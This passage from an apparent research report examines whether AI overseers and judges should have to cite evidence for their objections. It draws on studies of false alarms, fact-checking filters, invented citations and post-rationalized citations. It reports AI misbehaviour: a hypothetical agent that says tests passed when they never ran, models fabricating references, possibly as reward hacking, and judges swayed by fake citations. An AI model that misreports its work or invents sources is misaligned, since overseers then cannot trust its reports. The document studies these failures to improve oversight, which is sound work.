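| No review confirmed that a requirement was met | 60 | 170 |
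| A review seemed to count against the recommendation | 170 | 160 |
| All false alarms, including a few others | 592 | 342 |

Adding names eliminated the largest group of false alarms, but complaints about missing confirmation nearly tripled. Some overseers apparently rejected the same recommendations for a new reason once the old one was gone. Removing the reason an overseer gives for its false alarms may therefore not reduce them as much as expected.

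Chen and colleagues did not test a citation rule, but the counts also give a rough idea of what one would have done. A rule requiring the overseer to cite a review that counts against the recommendation would exclude the reasons in the first two rows, which make up about 70% of the false alarms without names and half of those with names. It would still allow the reasons in the third row, where the overseer had a real review to cite but misjudged what it proved. The rule would reduce recall very little here because the experimenters put a review revealing the error into every flawed task, but in real work such evidence may not exist.

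Telling overseers to object only when they are sure would not have had the same effect. The most suspicious model reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Two of the other models were at least 13 points less confident when they wrongly rejected one, so a confidence threshold could work for them. With a rule about evidence, a third party can check compliance without relying on the overseer's self-reported confidence.

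### When a system acts on the objections

A person can ignore a false objection, but a system that revises its work automatically may respond to one by damaging something that was correct. Kumar and colleagues measured this with 1,080 responses to instructions that set requirements such as a length, a format or a keyword. Gemini reviewed the responses, the models that had written them revised them once, and a program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the responses met.

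| What the writing model received | Requirements met after revision | Satisfied requirements it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 56 |
| Objections from an overseer that saw only the response | 70% | 331 |
| Objections from an overseer that also saw the instructions | 88% | 64 |
| Labels of the violated requirements, from the same informed overseer | 85% | 78 |
| A correct list of failures from the checking program | 90% | 13 |

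The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision, so objections from the uninformed overseer made them worse. Further rounds did more damage. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds. In the main experiment, the writing model broke 185 requirements that the overseer had wrongly reported as violated. It broke another 146 that the overseer had not mentioned, as a side effect of other changes.

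The overseer did nearly as much harm when it saw the user's request without the specific requirements as when it saw no instructions at all. The first case is less extreme and might arise if a company keeps the requirements in a separate policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did harm when it lacked this information. When it had the information, it improved the work on all three tasks in the study, whereas Gemini made no clear difference on factual questions and slightly worsened the arithmetic, possibly by chance.

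The labels in the fourth row resemble bare citations because they identify the requirement without explanation. They did somewhat worse than ordinary written objections. On the benefits form, an agent told only that it broke rule 7 might change the wrong thing. A citation helps a third party check an objection, but the agent fixing the fault may also need to know what is wrong.

The correct list did best mainly because it seldom led the writing model to break anything. The model fixed about as many requirements with it as with the other reports. False alarms therefore do more harm when nobody screens the objections than they do in a review for human readers, and the case for a strict filter is stronger.

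### Discarding verdicts without a matching passage

Pavlíček and colleagues tested such a filter in their fact-checking system. The judge returns a verdict together with a mark on each passage as for or against the claim, and the program changes the verdict to "not enough information" if it breaks any of four rules:

- **Matching passage:** a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way with enough confidence.
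- **Coverage:** a verdict of "supported" also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- **Conflict:** if the judge marked passages on both sides, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- **Attribution:** if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second call to the model checks whether the cited passages establish who said what and when.

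The program saves the judge's original verdict, which makes the effect of the rules easy to isolate. It cancelled 24 verdicts on a set of 293 claims, where a small set of documents made the evidence easy to find.

| Rule | Cancellations | Verdict had been right | Cancellation corrected it | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
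| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 220 to 215. The whole loss came from the 100 real-world claims, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65. The rules made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims. These are small numbers, but the loss on real-world claims recurred in every version of the system the experimenters tried.

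The attribution rule caused most of the errors, partly because the program applied it to claims that were not about anybody's statement. One claim said that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date. The word "declared" triggered the rule, and the program cancelled a correct refutation. Another claim said that 35% of revenue "goes to states", and the program took "states" for a verb. The check was also too strict. It rejected correct refutations that relied on evidence that a story came from a satirical website, because no source explicitly denied that the supposed speaker had said the words.

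The rule about matching passages is closest to an ordinary citation rule, and it performed better than the table suggests. In all five verdicts that were wrong both before and after the rule was applied, the judge had reasoned that the claim was false but entered "supported", as in the Labor Day case. The rule changed these verdicts to "not enough information", which still counts as wrong but no longer tells the reader that a false claim is supported. The judge's own marks on the passages pointed to the right verdict in all five cases, so a program that followed the marks would have corrected them. When ten different judges read the same evidence, 27 of their verdicts contradicted all the passages they had marked with confidence, and the marks were right in 19 of those cases.

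Two of the three correct verdicts that this rule cancelled each relied on two passages. Each passage supported only part of the claim, so the judge marked neither as full support. A rule that requires one sufficient passage will reject such conclusions, as the *Joiner* case suggested. A better rule would let the overseer cite several passages for one objection and say what each contributes.

### Objections and approvals

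These rules apply to both favorable and unfavorable verdicts, whereas a citation rule for overseers usually covers only objections. "Refuted" corresponds to an objection and "supported" to an approval. Pavlíček and colleagues list the judge's original verdict for 18 of the 24 cancellations, so objections can be separated from approvals in those 18 cases.

| Original verdict | Cancellations | Had been right | Had been wrong |
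|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted (an objection) | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Supported (an approval) | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Conflicting evidence | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Here the program removed eight correct objections to stop one false one, while its effect on approvals was much better. The attribution rule caused seven of those eight removals, so a better trigger might have saved several. In addition, two-thirds of the real-world claims were false, so a refutation was likely to be right before anyone checked it. The counts are enough to suggest that an organization should consider requiring evidence for approvals too, but they are too small to show that citation rules are generally worse for objections. On the benefits form, an overseer that reports "the tests passed" should have to cite the line in the log that shows it.

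The program's other rules also caused problems. In a test without the attribution rule, the ten judges, from eight families of models, read identical evidence, and the program cancelled 114 of their verdicts. It cancelled 57 correct verdicts, 22 cancellations corrected a mistake, and 35 made no difference to accuracy. The rules lowered the number of correct verdicts for seven judges, raised it for two and left it unchanged for one. The effects ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15.

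The judge that lost 15 had often reported that the evidence covered less of a claim than the coverage rule requires. The filter's results reflected a difference in how models fill in a form, rather than in how well they judge evidence. Any team that changes the model behind its overseer should therefore remeasure its filter's effect.

Across all ten judges, 476 verdicts on claims with a definite answer ended as "not enough information". The judges themselves chose 391 of these, and the program imposed only 85. Some of the judges' caution may have been justified, because the experimenters did not check whether the evidence in this part of the study was complete. But a team whose overseer declines to decide too often should look at the overseer's unfiltered verdicts first, because relaxing the filter may do little.

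### A larger record gives the overseer more to cite

In the tests above, the system searched a small set of documents that contained the relevant evidence and little else. Pavlíček and colleagues also checked the same claims against all of Wikipedia (about 20 million passages) or large archives of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on the two sets of Wikipedia claims and by 29 points on the real-world claims. The program now cancelled 37 verdicts. Twenty of those verdicts had been right, and six of the cancellations corrected a mistake.

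On the real-world claims, the system often failed to retrieve the pages that the human fact-checkers had cited. When it searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small set of documents, its accuracy hardly changed on claims that the evidence could settle. But on 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information", the number it got right fell from 49 to 14. The small set often contained nothing on the subject, so the system correctly gave no verdict, whereas in Wikipedia it found related passages and usually gave a definite verdict.

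Those verdicts all disagreed with the human labels, even though they had passed the program's checks and the judge had marked at least one passage as matching for each. The experimenters did not examine whether the passages justified the verdicts, so some of the labels may be wrong. In most cases, though, the judge probably accepted a related passage as proof. Adding documents to a record makes more harms citable, as in the formal models, but also supplies material for unsound objections. The check that a citation supports the objection therefore has to become more reliable as the record grows.

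### Citing one side of the evidence

An overseer can also satisfy a citation rule by citing a good passage and ignoring another that contradicts it. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether AI judges do this when they can see both. The judges received claims with evidence that human annotators had collected, and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

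One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, with a qualification for people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time, so the annotators labeled it as conflicting. A panel of three AI judges answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%. A real passage supported their verdict, so it would probably pass a rule that requires only a citation.

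Among 150 claims that the annotators had labeled as conflicting, the panel gave a one-sided verdict on 19%. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so on 21% to 48%. This happened even though the instructions described conflicting evidence in detail, gave three worked examples and told the judges not to reduce it to one side. The rates were higher, at about 59% to 64%, when the instructions only named the four possible answers.

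When Xu asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, they often recognized a conflict that they had left out of their verdict. Two judges answered reliably enough to analyze. Each identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where it had given a one-sided verdict. On claims where a one-sided verdict was correct, each reported a conflict less than 12% of the time.

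Xu also tried several remedies within the judging process. Confidence thresholds did not separate these mistakes from correct verdicts. Having the judge break the claim down before giving a verdict helped three of the four models, but corrected only about half of the one-sided verdicts. For the best model, much of the gain came from calling evidence conflicting when it was not. Using a separate model to classify the evidence was worse, cutting accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 39%.

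The exact rates depend on the annotators' labels, which nobody has independently confirmed for the conflicting cases. People can reasonably disagree about whether a qualification amounts to a conflict. The pattern still matters for overseers, which can make a false accusation by quoting one log line and omitting a later one.

A citation rule could guard against this by making the overseer cite the strongest contrary passage it found, or state that it looked and found none. The conflict rule in the fact-checking system uses the same idea. When that system searched the small set of documents, the conflict rule was the only one that cancelled verdicts without cancelling any correct ones, but five cases are weak evidence. The rule works only if the judge marks the contrary passage honestly.

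### When only formal evidence counts

The strictest rule would accept only objections that a computer can prove. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) describes a tool that comes close to this for mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the statement it proves is the one somebody meant, so a person or an AI overseer has to compare the formal statement with its description in ordinary language.

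The tool searches for formal signs that a statement is wrong. It looks for a counterexample and checks whether the assumptions contradict each other, which would make the statement trivially true. It also removes assumptions one at a time to see whether the statement needs them. For example, suppose a theorem says that n − m + m = n when m is at most n. The tool can show that this assumption is necessary by trying n = 0 and m = 1. Subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1 rather than 0.

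Che and colleagues ran these checks on 1,527 statements already labeled as matching or not matching their descriptions. They also asked an AI judge, Qwen3.5-122B, for its opinion without requiring formal evidence. The judge's totals can be calculated from their results for each group of statements.

| Basis for the objection | Objections | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or contradictory assumptions | 47 | 45 | 96% | 5% |
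| The same, or an unneeded assumption | 85 | 75 | 88% | 8% |
| AI judge's opinion | 906 | 792 | 87% | 87% |

Formal evidence was hardly ever wrong. Even the two apparent mistakes in the first row may be labeling errors, since both statements are false when n = 0. But it missed about 19 in 20 of the faulty statements. Most of these were true and consistent but didn't mean what the author intended, a fault that only the ordinary-language description can reveal. An overseer could still quote that description next to the formal statement, so an ordinary citation rule would allow many objections that the formal standard excludes.

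When the experimenters added the evidence to the judge's instructions, accuracy barely changed, going from 84.5% to 84.0%, mainly because the judge had already found most of the same faults. When they let a counterexample or contradiction override the judge, seven verdicts changed and five improved. This modest gain, with no visible downside, suggests using proof to overrule an opinion rather than ignoring every opinion that lacks proof.

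Formal evidence was more useful on harder material. Among 143 graduate-level statements, the judge objected to 78 and was right in 40 cases, or about half. Eight objections were based on formal evidence, including unneeded assumptions, and seven of those were right. A reader with limited time would do well to start with those eight, but would miss most of the faults by stopping there.

### The price of a strict rule

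The formula from the discussion of formal models can quantify this trade-off. About 61% of the statements were faulty. The judge caught 87% of the faulty ones and raised false alarms on about 20% of the sound ones. Accepting only counterexamples and contradictions would reduce the catch rate to about 5% and the false alarm rate to about 0.3%. This strict rule would be worthwhile only if a missed fault did less than about 15% as much harm as a false alarm, a condition few organizations would accept for anything important.

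Faults are unusually common in this collection, and the strict rule compares better when they are rare. If one statement in 20 were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, the strict rule would be better as long as a miss was less than about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be reasonable for minor faults in routine work, but the rule would still be a poor one for serious harms.

High precision also doesn't show that strict evidence discriminates better. The signal detection formulas give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 for the judge and about 1.1 for the formal checks. The figure for the checks is shaky because it depends on the two disputed false alarms, but it fits the other results, since the checks are precise largely because they seldom object. The evidence so far is mixed on whether real citation rules raise d′. Hosho's request for citations may have raised it slightly,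 while the fact-checking program cancelled correct verdicts twice as often as it corrected wrong ones.

Recall fell by half a point when the overseer had to cite and by about 80 points when only formal proof counted. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to strictness. No published experiment appears to have compared letting an overseer judge freely, asking it to cite, and discarding its inadequately cited objections on the same work. Such a comparison would take fairly few resources. An experimenter could have one overseer review the same material with and without an instruction to cite, save every objection, and score both sets before and after removing the objections without adequate citations. The material would have to include real faults that no passage in the record can prove. Without such faults, as in the restaurant tasks, even the strictest rule would seem to reduce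 recall very little.

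## Measurements of whether citations are real, supportive and faithful

The experiments so far mostly counted right and wrong verdicts. A reader who relies on a cited objection also needs the citation to be good, and AI models often cite badly. Researchers have measured this mainly in systems that answer questions or write research reports. The same models also work as overseers, so these measurements are a reasonable guide to how an overseer will cite when required to.

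### What can be wrong with a citation

The simplest test is *existence*, which an overseer fails if it cites a source that does not exist or quotes words that the source does not contain.

A real source can still fail to support the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives the example of an AI search engine that said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The search engine cited a real NASA page, but the page was about Webb confirming its first such planet, not taking the first image of one.

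A source can also be real and support the claim, yet have nothing to do with why the system made it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that states from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a passage that supports the statement. They call this *post-rationalization*. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was in the model's input, supports the statement, and causally affected it.

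### Invented sources

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it without web search. A program then searched four bibliographic indexes for each title the models gave. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that was in none of the indexes. The rate ranged from 10% to 98% across models and was 35% for the five models released in 2026.

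Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall rate of invented references, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13%. When an overseer has no source, declining to cite one is still more useful than inventing one, if the citation rule lets the overseer say it has no source and keep its objection.

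References to real papers had errors too. When the title and identifier both led to the same real paper, the author list was correct only 52% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the model usually got the first author right and made up the others. Some responses paired a real title with the identifier of an unrelated paper, in one case a paper about orthodontics. A program that checks only whether an identifier leads to a paper would accept these references.

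Web search helps a great deal. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems cited. If an address did not work, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses neither worked nor had an archived copy, so they had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but a few of the addresses may have belonged to real pages that the archive never saved.

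When three models were given a tool that checks links, dead links fell below 1% of citations for all three. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors.

Peer reviewers do not reliably catch invented citations. *HALLMARK* (2026) cites a count by the company GPTZero, which found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. An audit of biomedical papers, summarized in *Hallucination Detector* (2026), found that the share with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. An overseer whose record includes recent literature may therefore cite a real paper that relies on a fake one. Automatic screening also makes errors.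 ICLR, another AI conference, ran a reference checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false positives.

Court cases are especially hard to cite from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) gave 21 models legal questions based on real judicial opinions and asked for the cases that the court had cited. Every model scored below 7 out of 100. A real and relevant case counted as a miss if the court had not cited it, so the scores do not measure invention alone.

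The same benchmark also tests whether models can find errors in citations written by someone else, which is closer to an overseer's job. Scores were higher on this task, and the paper concludes that checking citations is easier than producing them. But a model would get 40 points by reporting an error in every paragraph, even if it never supplied the right correction. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48, so most of them may have been raising false alarms almost everywhere.

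### When a request for citations produces fake ones

Asking a model for sources, as a citation rule does, can lead it to invent them. Naboulsi (2026) tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. Twelve open models at different stages of training answered 900 questions about law, medicine and other research. Each question came in four versions, including a neutral one, one that asked for at least two citations, and one that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

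Among models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, 34% of answers to the neutral version contained an invented citation. Asking for citations raised this to 74%. Asking for longer answers raised it only to 45%, so length explains a minor part of the effect. These figures correct for citations that Naboulsi's checking program wrongly accepted as real. Without the correction, asking for citations raised the share from 32% to 57%. Some of the increase comes from answers having more citations, each of which can be fake, but an effect remained after adjusting for the number of citations.

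By contrast, three of the four raw models Naboulsi tested invented fewer citations when asked for them. But raw models rarely cited anything, so this result is weak evidence about their honesty.

Naboulsi asked whether the fake citations are *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. The main registered prediction, that invention would rise most steeply on questions about obscure but real works because the incentive for a convincing fake is strongest there, failed. Invention rose steeply with post-training on every kind of question, and on the obscure works it went from 5% to 57% of answers. Most of the rise had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before the later stages that reward it for preferred ones.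 This timing fits imitation at least as well as reward. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that simply following the request could produce the same results.

The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. But *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer open models. Without internet access, models released in 2026 cite far more than their 2025 predecessors and also give more fake references per response. This may be because developers now train models to search and cite, and the models keep citing when they have no search tool.

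A request for citations is therefore riskiest when the overseer has no sources to consult. Permission to admit uncertainty helps somewhat. In Naboulsi's study, it cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. In a side experiment with *LegalCiteBench*, an instruction not to guess made two of three models abstain much more often but did not help any of them find the right case.

### How researchers score support

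Liu and colleagues defined two measures that later work has largely kept. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their citations fully support, taken together. The test is whether an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the cited pages, ..." followed by the statement. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that do useful work:

citation precision = (F + P) / N,

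where N is the number of citations and F the number that fully support their statement on their own. P counts citations that support only part of a statement, but only if the citations attached to it support the whole statement together and none of them does so alone.

Suppose an overseer makes three statements in its review of the benefits form. First, it states that the agent reported passing tests it had skipped, and cites both the report and the log line. Each citation establishes half of the statement, so both count. Second, it states that company policy requires the tests, but cites a page of the policy about something else. Third, it states that the new wording drives applicants away, and cites nothing. Citation recall is 1 in 3 because only the first statement is supported, and citation precision is 2 in 3 because two of the three citations count. The F1 score, which is the harmonic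 mean of the two, is 0.44.

Citation recall is largely unrelated to an overseer's recall, the share of real faults it finds. An overseer that proves one fault and misses nine gets a perfect score on both of Liu's measures. A similar problem affects the scoring of AI answers. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compares models on a task where all the correct facts are known, and finds that scoring precision alone favors models that make few claims. When the score also counted how many of the facts a model covered, the ranking changed in all three languages tested.

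### Support rates from 2022 to 2026

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early attempt at DeepMind to train a model to cite. GopherCite answered questions from web pages and attached a quotation. As it wrote the quotation, a program restricted it to text that appeared in the source, so it could not misquote. Before that constraint was added, the model copied perfectly about 75% of the time. Human raters found the answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions that people had typed into Google, and for 67% of requests for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

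A year later, Liu and colleagues had people rate four commercial AI search engines and found worse results, with an average citation recall of 51.5% and citation precision of 74.5%. The answers that seemed most helpful tended to have the least accurate citations, probably because engines that copied closely from their sources gave well-supported answers that often failed to address the question.

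*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that, even with web search, about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made had no support in the sources it cited.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest recent figures, from a test of 14 models that search the web and write reports. A program matched each sentence with its citation and fetched the page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence.

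| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Many of the citations don't support the claims they are attached to, but a reader has to compare the page with the sentence to find that out. Someone who only clicks a few links and sees relevant pages would conclude that the citations are excellent.

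GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations but had the lowest support rate of the commercial models. Support also fell when the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150. The share of sentences with support dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models confuse facts from different pages when they have read too many. For an overseer, this is another drawback of a large record, besides the extra material it provides for unsound objections.

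These support rates may be somewhat too low. When a single citation followed several sentences, the program applied it to all of them, although the model may have meant it only for the last. The judge also counted sentences as unsupported when it was unsure.

The judges make mistakes as well. Leung and colleagues tested eight AI judges on citations with known labels. The judges' F1 scores were between 0.65 and 0.75 on whether the source backs the facts, and the differences between judges were too small to be reliable. The best judge scored 0.91 on the easier question of whether the source is relevant.

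A team can therefore automate the check that a cited source exists with some confidence, but not yet the check that it supports the claim. An overseer that works from a short session log should cite more accurately than an agent that has read dozens of web pages, so the rates above are most relevant to overseers that cite outside literature.

### Why a supported claim can be false

A citation can fully support a false claim, because the source may be wrong. The agent that rewrote the benefits form reported that the tests had passed, but they never ran. An overseer that approves the work and quotes this report is citing a real source that fully supports its false statement. Liu's measures would not catch the error, since they check only whether a statement holds "according to the cited pages".

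Menick and colleagues tried to be stricter by telling their raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Even so, they warn that their system sometimes chose misleading evidence from authoritative sources, and they did not try to filter out untrustworthy pages. A source can also be out of date, or true only in a context that the quotation leaves out.

The best remedy for an overseer is probably to rank the contents of the record by reliability. Courts trust routine records more than a party's own account, and a team could likewise require the overseer to cite the automatic log rather than the agent's summary when both cover the same event.

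### Testing whether the source made a difference

Nobody can read a model's reasons directly, so researchers change the sources and check how the citations change. Wallat and colleagues asked Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents, to answer questions using five passages. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and asked again. The original source was normally still available, so a model that had relied on it should not have needed to cite the altered passage.

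How often the model cited the altered passage depended on where Wallat and colleagues pasted the phrase. The model cited it in 12% of cases when they used a random document, 57% when they used a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had already cited the document for something else. People usually quote the 57% figure, but it applies to one model and one kind of placement. Wallat and colleagues also did not measure how often the model would have cited these passages without the phrase.

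Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

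The control showed that adding words to a passage that the model already cites for another sentence gives misleading results. The model will probably cite that passage again with or without the added words, and adding them made it slightly less likely to cite the passage anywhere in its answer. Relevant passages that the model had not cited needed no separate control run. Deleting the added words restores the original input exactly, and the model did not cite the passage for that claim when given the original input. Every citation that moved to such a passage must therefore be due to the added words.

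| Source of the questions | Citations that moved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize this as roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. That fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but the three together give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight, and the rate on web pages was much lower. These figures are lower than 57% partly because Wallat and colleagues left out answers in which the original phrase did not reappear. Leaving those out here would raise 14% to only slightly above 20%, so most of the gap must come from the model, the prompt or the choice of words to plant.

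Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, and the only clear change was that one agent cited slightly less faithfully on the web pages. This is unsurprising, since the rewards didn't penalize citing the wrong passage. However, the agents normally run their own searches, and in this test they were all given the same five passages.

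The test measures faithfulness only indirectly. The altered passage contains the claim's wording, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it. The model could also have added a citation that doesn't move after producing the claim, if it picked the best match both times. The true rate of post-rationalization could therefore be lower or higher than the share of citations that move.

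Post-rationalization comes partly from the order in which a model produces its answer and its evidence. GopherCite wrote its answer before its quotation, and Menick and colleagues say that their training did nothing to ensure that the quotation reflected the model's reasons. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) reversed the order in *Attribute First, then Generate*, where the system selects passages and then writes from them. An overseer could likewise collect suspicious log lines before it forms a view, although it may already have formed one.

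### Whether an auditor should care

When someone is deciding on a single objection, faithfulness hardly matters if the citation fully supports it. For example, a log line showing that the agent skipped the tests supports the objection regardless of what led the overseer to raise it. American courts similarly accept a traffic stop that is legally justified, even if it is a pretext. An auditor who insisted on faithful citations would also have to reject sound objections for a reason that nobody can verify in an individual case.

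When the cited evidence is only partial, however, the auditor needs to know how the overseer found a passage to judge how much it proves. An overseer that decides first and searches afterwards will look for passages that fit, and in a large record it can find some for false objections too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can find a suggestive passage for nine in ten true objections and six in ten false ones. Finding a passage then multiplies the odds that the objection is right by only 1.5. If the overseer could find such a passage for only one in ten false objections, the factor would be 9.

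Faithfulness also matters for predicting what the overseer will do next. Suppose it objects to a form because the writing style seems suspicious, but cites a rule about log lines. A developer who fixes the log lines will get another objection, and the next form may still break the rule even if it draws no objection. An auditor therefore needs to check faithfulness when certifying the overseer itself, but not when settling individual objections that the cited evidence fully supports.

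### References that sway AI judges

When an AI model reads the review, a citation may persuade it without proving anything. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Chen and colleagues added invented references to one of two answers and measured how often judges shifted toward it. Both AI and human judges shifted to some extent. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues also found that fake citations changed AI judges' decisions, and that some models were much less affected than others.

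Naming a text's source can also change how a model judges it. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), Germani and Spitale had four models rate their agreement with thousands of short texts. The models largely agreed with one another when they were not told who had written a text. When the instructions attributed the same text to a person from China, agreement with it fell, even in a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

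The number of citations may itself affect how answers are scored. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about which sources were real. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher than the raw models' answers in 86% of pairs, largely because the post-trained models' answers had more citations.

Not every test shows this weakness. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models web pages that disagreed on contentious questions. The models' answers mostly matched the pages most relevant to the question, and whether a page included scientific references had little effect. These models were choosing between documents rather than grading answers, which may explain the difference.

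An organization can remove much of the risk by controlling what the AI reader sees. A program can delete references that fail the existence test and replace the rest with the cited passages, without author or journal names, so that the reader has to judge the text itself. This loses some information, because a reader sometimes has good reason to trust one source more than another, but a person can restore the names for objections that depend on them.

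### How quickly and accurately people check citations

The strongest practical argument for a citation rule is that it makes objections quick to check. Menick and colleagues expected an exact quotation to be faster to check than a link to a whole page, and later studies that timed people mostly support this. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared cited answers ranging from direct quotation to free summary. People took up to three times as long to verify the summaries, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, but people also found the summaries far more useful. Liu and colleagues found the same conflict between helpfulness and accuracy.

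Precise pointers to a source can speed up checking even without quotations. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) linked phrases in AI-written text to the exact table cells they came from, which made checking about 20% faster. Slobodkin and colleagues' system cited short passages instead of whole documents, which also saved checkers time.

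In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had people judge factual claims using retrieved passages, an AI model's explanation, or both. People given only the explanation were faster than those given only the passages and about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong. Giving people both was no better than giving them the passages alone. Similarly, in the early debate experiments, extracts from the story helped judges but arguments added nothing.

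Many readers also don't check citations at all. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less. A citation rule can therefore make a reader too trusting unless somebody regularly opens a sample of the sources.

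These studies concern answers and summaries, and none timed people checking an overseer's objections, but we can use them to roughly test an earlier calculation. In that invented example, a cited objection took a quarter as long to check as an uncited one, and the rule was worth having unless a missed harm was more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. If a citation saves only 20% of the time, the threshold is still about 13, because most of the saving comes from having fewer objections to read. If a good citation cuts checking time to a third, but four in ten citations don't support the objection and the reader then has to do a full check as well, the threshold is about 14.

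## Tests with missing or silent sources

People can check a good citation quickly, but when an overseer cites nothing, they have nothing to check and can't tell why it gave no citation.

### Four reasons for having nothing to cite

The benefits form can illustrate four different situations in which an overseer stays silent because it has no source.

| Situation | Example | What could reveal a harm |
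|---|---|---|
| No harm occurred | The agent changed a heading, and applicants finish the form as easily as before | Nothing, because there is no harm |
| The record contains the harm, but the overseer did not find it | A shelter complained by email about "the address question", and the overseer searched for "wording" | A better search |
| The harm occurred, but nobody recorded it | Applicants without a fixed address close the page, and the website does not log unfinished forms | A new measurement, such as a trial with applicants |
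| The harm is new, and no category for it exists | Many agencies use the same AI agent, so the same people fail on every agency's form, but each agency counts only its own unfinished forms | Somebody who notices the pattern and describes it |

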